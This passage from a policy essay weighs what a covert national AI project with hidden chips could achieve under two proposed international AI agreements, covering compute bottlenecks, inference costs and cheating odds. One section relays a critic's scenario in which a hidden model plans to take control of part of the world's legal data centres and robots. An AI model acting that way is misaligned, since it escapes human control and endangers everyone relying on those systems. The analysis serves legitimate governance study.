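The other version counts how many experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as its best ones. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they needed the experiments.

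Neither estimate is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments at the same level every year, so the data could hardly show a company replacing them with anything else. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts computing for experiments at nine times that for final training, rather than a third, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training.

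More recent work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, though it notes that they could be a bottleneck.

Which of the two versions applies to a hidden project depends on what it is trying to build. With 1% of a rival's chips, it can run as many experiments as the rival if its models are 1% of the size. It is short of experiments only if it has to test at the rival's scale, so the economists' disagreement again depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

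### Progress on a fixed number of chips

A hidden project probably could not add many chips once inspections began. It would therefore depend on what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating with no extra people or chips. They estimate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, though that figure has been rising.

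Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about what would happen once AI could do all of the research. Using historical estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about 18 months if there were no other bottlenecks. Possible bottlenecks include a lack of experiments and the length of training runs, since a single run can take three months or more.

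If this happened, a hidden project that started slowly could eventually move very fast. Legal developers with more chips would normally go through the same process sooner, but if an agreement forbade this, the hidden project would be the only one accelerating.

### Signs to look for

The strongest evidence so far that thinking limits AI research comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

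The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. IFP notes that Epoch AI's own tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Outsiders can't check the most relevant part, the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

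Even if the finding is right, it applies to a company with a huge number of chips. Anthropic may have had more experiments to run than people to set them up, in which case agents could speed up the work a great deal. A hidden project would have plenty of agents but not enough chips for their experiments.

An episode at OpenAI weakly suggests that chips are scarce even there. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and researchers' use of chips for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting chips to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

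It would be clearer evidence that the supply of chips limits progress if a company kept adding agents but progressed more slowly once it stopped adding compute for experiments. Further evidence would be methods that looked good in small models but regularly failed in large ones. Evidence against this would be a method from a university-sized laboratory that cut the cost of the largest models several-fold, or small developers that kept up with large ones for years using a fraction of the chips.

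Companies could help by publishing how they divide their spending among people, experiments and research agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much goes to agents. It would be even better for a developer to run a direct test by giving thousands of copies of its best model 1,000 chips for experiments, letting them work for three months, and then trying their best ideas at full scale. Anyone drafting an agreement would want to know the result, since it would come close to measuring what a hidden project could do.

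### What a hidden project gets for free

A hidden project could build on other people's discoveries without publishing its own. It could read every published paper, download open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and use the same free software as everyone else.

A new model design or a better training procedure spreads easily because it fits in a short paper. Large collections of training exercises, or software written for one type of chip, are much harder to copy from a description. Methods that work well only at large scale would be public but of limited use to a project that could not reach that scale.

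AI developers now keep much of their research secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. An agreement that required open research would end this secrecy and give a hidden project more to copy. This is one reason the AI Futures Project would prefer that the AI progress allowed under such an agreement come from adding chips rather than from new algorithms.

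Public methods do not help a hidden project catch up, because its rivals can use them too. If everyone's models need a tenth of the compute to run, a state with 1% of the world's chips still has about 1% of the copies. Only a method it kept to itself would change that share.

But many of the uses described above, such as searching for a flaw in a cipher, take a roughly fixed amount of computing, so public progress in AI is enough for them. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. At a threefold yearly gain, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, if the improvements became public and worked at that size. A state that wanted its hidden chips for codebreaking could use them all for that and leave AI research to the rest of the world.

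## Mass deployment: what a hidden project is worth under two treaty plans

A few hundred chips may be enough to find a flaw in a cipher. But some of the best-known arguments about AI and national power are based on the assumption that a country gains most by running AI in every laboratory, factory and military unit at once. On this view, a hidden project might discover a few useful secrets and still fall far behind a rival with a hundred times as many legal chips.

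How far it falls behind depends on the agreement, since some proposals let legal AI keep growing under supervision and others stop it.

### Millions of copies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected that the chips used to train a powerful model could then run "millions" of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) treats the number of copies as important for policy because it affects how much a new model can change as soon as it is ready.

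A state might be able to hide enough chips for a small version of this. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second, so a copy running at ten times human speed writes about 80. The middle figure used above is ten copies per chip at 20 tokens a second each, or 200 in total. At that rate, a million copies would take about 420,000 chips at ten times human speed and 4.2 million at a hundred times. The true numbers would be higher, because a chip writes less in total when each copy runs faster. Still, the largest estimate of hidden compute, 1.5 million chips in 2029, would be enough for a million copies at ten times human speed. A stock of 10,000 chips would run about 24,000 copies at that speed.

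But a country also needs places to test its thinkers' ideas. Amodei expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, not weeks, because experiments take time. Even that pace would require laboratories and hospitals to test a huge number of ideas in parallel. The hidden copies would have to pass their ideas to outside laboratories, and the government would find it hard to explain where thousands of good ideas had suddenly come from.

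### What won the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 lives, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 lives. Aschenbrenner attributes the lopsided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

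He argues that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years ahead in AI might then have as great an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He also expects robot factories to multiply, so that the leading country could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Its economy might grow by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy grows almost 14-fold in ten years, while at 3% it grows by about a third. If two countries started out with equal economies, the faster-growing one would be about ten times as large after those ten years.

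Mass deployment would not fit in a hidden building. Running a billion copies at ten per chip would take 100 million chips, half the world total that the *AI 2040* scenario assumes for the start of 2029. Making drones and interceptors takes mines, power stations and assembly lines, and soldiers have to learn to use these weapons.

Stealth aircraft show how little an idea may be worth to the country that has it first. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971, and an engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed saw how to use it to design a plane that radar could barely detect. That plane, the F-117, entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union gained nothing from the idea, and the United States needed two decades, a large aircraft industry and trained crews to benefit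 from it. The United States had fewer than 60 of the planes when the Gulf War began, which shows that equipment can be decisive even in small numbers.

Technology may not fully explain the result, either. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons did so much damage because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. If he is right, a state would need well-trained forces as well as better weapons.

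Aschenbrenner allows for one exception. He writes that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, even before wide deployment, for example by shutting down a rival's armed forces through hacking. This part of his argument fits a hidden project best, but it assumes that the rival has nothing comparable to defend itself with, so it depends on how good the rival's legal AI is.

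### One hundredth of the copies

The number of copies also matters less if each copy needs more computing power to do good work. Better training improves every copy at once, whereas inference scaling takes extra chip time on every task. Ord points out that if a developer reaches a given level of performance by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only one hundredth as many tasks.

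Ten thousand hidden chips that would have run 100,000 copies would then do the work of only 1,000 copies. A rival with 100 million legal chips would drop from a billion copies to 10 million, still 10,000 times as many as the hidden project. A billion extra workers would transform any country's economy, but 10 million would have a much smaller effect, since many countries already have more workers than that.

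Each day's work would also cost more. A day's work that takes a million tokens would cost $15 at Kimi K3's price, or $1,500 with a hundredfold increase, which is more than most professionals earn in a day. Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than those workers for a while. Companies would then have less reason to deploy them widely and less revenue to buy more chips.

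By the same analysis, a state with only a few problems to solve has an advantage. Ord notes that someone who wants high performance on a small number of tasks can increase the inference used on each, perhaps 100,000-fold. He is describing people who might steal a model to obtain dangerous information, but a state with a covert model is in much the same position.

The table shows how many tasks different hidden stocks of chips could complete in a year at 200 tokens a second per chip. An ordinary task here takes a million tokens, close to the low end of Epoch AI's range for a day of software work.

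| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Ordinary tasks | 100 times the inference | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 million | 63,000 | 630 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 63 million | 630,000 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 100,000 | 630 million | 6.3 million | 63,000 | 6,300 |

Developers have already run searches of this kind. The attack on reduced AES used a billion tokens, equivalent to 1,000 ordinary tasks. By the rough estimate above, OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem used the equivalent of over 60,000 ordinary tasks.

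It is less clear how much extra inference improves the answers. Ord cites an Epoch AI finding that ten times the inference can improve performance about as much as three to ten times the training compute. In his own example, a model with 10,000 times the inference performs like one trained with 1,000 times the compute. The gains are largest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. With 2025 methods, the gains often levelled off after inference had grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold, though developers were working to raise that limit.

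A limit like this would help the smaller side. Suppose a search stops improving after 10 billion tokens. A state with 1,000 chips reaches that point in 14 hours. A rival with a million chips gains nothing by searching longer on the same problem, although it can work on many more problems. If answers kept improving without limit, the rival could always use its extra chips to get a better one.

### What rivals may lawfully run

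In Plan A, legal AI keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Under the plan, the United States and China ban the runaway progress that could follow if AI took over AI research. They move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both can inspect, and developers publish their research. The two countries also cap the capability of legal models and raise the cap together, pausing the increases in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. These models would be available to everyone in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten.

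By then the number of legal AIs would be doubling once or twice a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. A hidden stock of chips that can't grow would quickly shrink as a share of the total. If 1.5 million hidden chips are 0.75% of the world's total in 2029 and the legal total doubles every year, their share falls to about 0.02% by 2034.

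The group calls a full shutdown of AI development Plan S. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a detailed agreement that comes close to this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. People can keep using existing AI. A rival would therefore still have the best model it had openly developed by the day the agreement took effect, but it could not build a better one.

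Scher and colleagues designed these rules to stop dangerous models from being created. They write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement must also control inference, which would take more invasive measures. A state that secretly held such a model when it signed would create this situation. Even the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could generate a billion tokens in under four days, as many as the AES search used.

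They also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. In a race to find the same flaw, though, the share also matters.

### What 100,000 hidden chips are worth

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, a critic suggested a harsher version of Plan S, in which countries would destroy many of their AI chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A Plan A co-author thought this might be as good as Plan A or even better, but he warned that a hidden project with 100,000 chips "doesn't really confer much geostrategic advantage in Plan A", whereas in Plan S it might.

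He imagined that in 2040, talks on how to restart AI safely are still dragging on. The hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times better since 2030, while nobody else has made any progress. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years.

The difference comes from what the rival is allowed to run. In the search for a submarine-detection method or a flaw in a cipher, each side's chance of being first was its share of all the attempts, as long as the models were equally good. Now suppose that one attempt by the hidden model is worth k attempts by a legal one. With H hidden chips and L legal chips working on the same problem, the hidden project's chance of finding the answer first is

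k × H ÷ (k × H + L)

The table uses 100,000 hidden chips and assumes that one side or the other does find the answer.

| Rival's legal chips on the same problem | Equal models (k = 1) | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 million | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Plan A, k would probably be 1 or less for most of the period because legal models keep improving, and the rival could put millions of chips on a problem it cared about. In a complete shutdown, the rival would have no chips, so even a mediocre hidden model would come first. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose falls in between, because the rival would keep its chips but k could rise each year if the hidden project continued its research. If algorithms 10 to 100 times better meant a k of 10 to 100, the hidden project would have a 50% to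 91% chance of coming first against a million legal chips. That assumption is generous, because training models more efficiently doesn't necessarily make each attempt at a problem that much better.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours of another reason to prefer Plan A. If governments suspect a hidden project, they can let the legal projects go a little faster to stay ahead of it, which they could not do under a shutdown. They could not simply race, because the hidden project would copy what they published. They would also need a rough idea of how far the hidden project had got, which no government is likely to know with much confidence.

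He also argues that people who fear a small hidden project should worry even more about today's large legal ones. If 100,000 chips in a basement could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could presumably do it in months. This is a good argument against the status quo, but it applies less to a shutdown, where the large projects would have stopped.

### Whether robots and data centres help a cheat

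The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion was not convinced that hidden projects are more dangerous in a shutdown. He thought spies had a more than 70% chance of finding one, and that countries frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories would then bomb it. He also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden project with no new chips might not last until 2040.

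He argues that a hidden model could act on its ideas more easily under Plan A, which fills the world with data centres, robots and drones. In a world with few chips or robots, the model would first have to get people to build them, and others would notice. Under Plan A, a hidden model smarter than the legal ones could plan how to take control of a few percent of the legal chips and connect itself to existing machines.

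This is the argument for mass deployment again, except that the cheater would use equipment other people had built. It is a serious objection to Plan A if a hidden model gets well ahead of the legal ones. But legal models would be guarding those data centres, and in Plan A they would probably be stronger than the hidden model. The objection also hardly applies to codebreaking or political advice, which don't require robots. For those uses, a state would gain more from its hidden model in a shutdown than under Plan A.

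A hidden stock of chips could also gain value suddenly under Plan A. The critic mentions that the plan begins with a temporary full shutdown, during which legal AI could not pull ahead of a hidden model that was close to the best in the world. A breakdown of the agreement could have a similar effect, because each country is then supposed to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, either with remote kill switches or by seizing sites in third countries. This is meant to return both sides to where they started, but after five years of doubling it would also raise the hidden stock's share of the remaining chips from 0.02% back to 0.75%.

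### The odds of winning and the price of failure

To win, a covert project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that one in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. However, *Additional research for Plan A*, the same team's list of open questions, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

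Low odds don't settle the matter anyway. If a project succeeds with probability p, success is worth V and failure costs C, the gamble pays when

p × V > (1 − p) × C

With p at 10%, V must exceed nine times C. Some leaders might accept those odds if failure meant sanctions and success brought the complete military dominance that Aschenbrenner describes, but few would if failure meant the bombing of data centres and a possible war.

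The calculation also leaves out anything the project gains along the way, because victory here means winning the race to superintelligence. A state that loses the race might still have read its rival's messages for two years, which takes only a small part of the total chips. However, it could get the same benefit from a much smaller project, which would be harder to find and might lead to milder punishment if found.

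A reader of the group's blog objected that China might benefit from the agreement regardless of how its covert project turned out, because Plan A would slow the United States down. That gives China a reason to sign but not to cheat, since it would get the same slowdown by complying, without the risk of being caught.

### Work that legal models refuse

A rival's legal AI may not help it if the rival cannot use that AI for the same work as the covert model. Developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, and an agreement might forbid others. In Plan A, countries would limit AI-assisted industrial growth to heavily monitored zones, partly to stop people from misusing new technology. A covert model could attack a cipher or work on a banned weapon while equally capable legal models refused. The rival would then have no legal chips working on the problem, as in the last row of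 the table, even though it owned millions.

This matters less for governments than for ordinary users, since governments can obtain versions with fewer restrictions. American weapons laboratories already run a frontier model on a classified network. A rival can also protect itself without doing banned work, by using legal models to look for flaws in its own software, design stronger ciphers or develop vaccines. Its searches for flaws are more likely to succeed because it knows its own systems better than any attacker does.

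In cryptography, though, looking for a flaw to repair is the same work as looking for one to exploit. If a model refuses to break ciphers, its owner can't use it to find out which ones to replace, so defenders would need an exception to the rule.

Another objection is that the hidden project needs only one secret, while defenders have to protect everything. Suppose a state has 10,000 hidden chips and its rival has a million legal ones, a hundred times as many. If the rival divides its chips equally among 1,000 systems it wants to protect, each system gets 1,000. The state can put all its hidden chips on one system, where it would have ten times as many as the rival and, if the models are equal, a 91% chance of finding a flaw first.

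But the defenders can search before the attacker does, and they can finish quickly. A search on the scale of the one that broke HAWK takes at most 33,000 chip-hours, so a million chips could run 720 of these a day and cover all 1,000 systems in a day and a half. If longer searches rarely find anything new, the defenders will have repaired most of the flaws before the attacker starts. If they keep finding more, however, the attacker can always search one system more thoroughly than the defenders can search all of them. The point at which extra inference stops helping therefore matters as much to defenders as how many chips they have.

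The one secret might instead be the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that sudden advances that need far less computing power than the leading developers use have been rare. He would worry more if there were some reason to expect Plan A to make them more common. This is reasonable, but a record of only a few decades can't rule out an exception.

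Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology will be enough. They say some weapons, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo thinks most misuse by weak groups is manageable, but that he also makes an exception for biological weapons. In other areas, such as computer network security, defenders may win in the end but be exposed while they catch up.

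That period could be long even with excellent legal AI. Suppose a hidden model finds a flaw in a common cipher, legal models find it three months later, and users need four years to replace the cipher. The attacker can use the flaw for up to 51 months. Doubling the number of legal chips might bring the discovery forward by six weeks and shorten this period by only 3%, while replacing the cipher twice as fast would shorten it by almost half.

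Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the first three months could also grow into years if the hidden model kept improving while the defenders' models did not.
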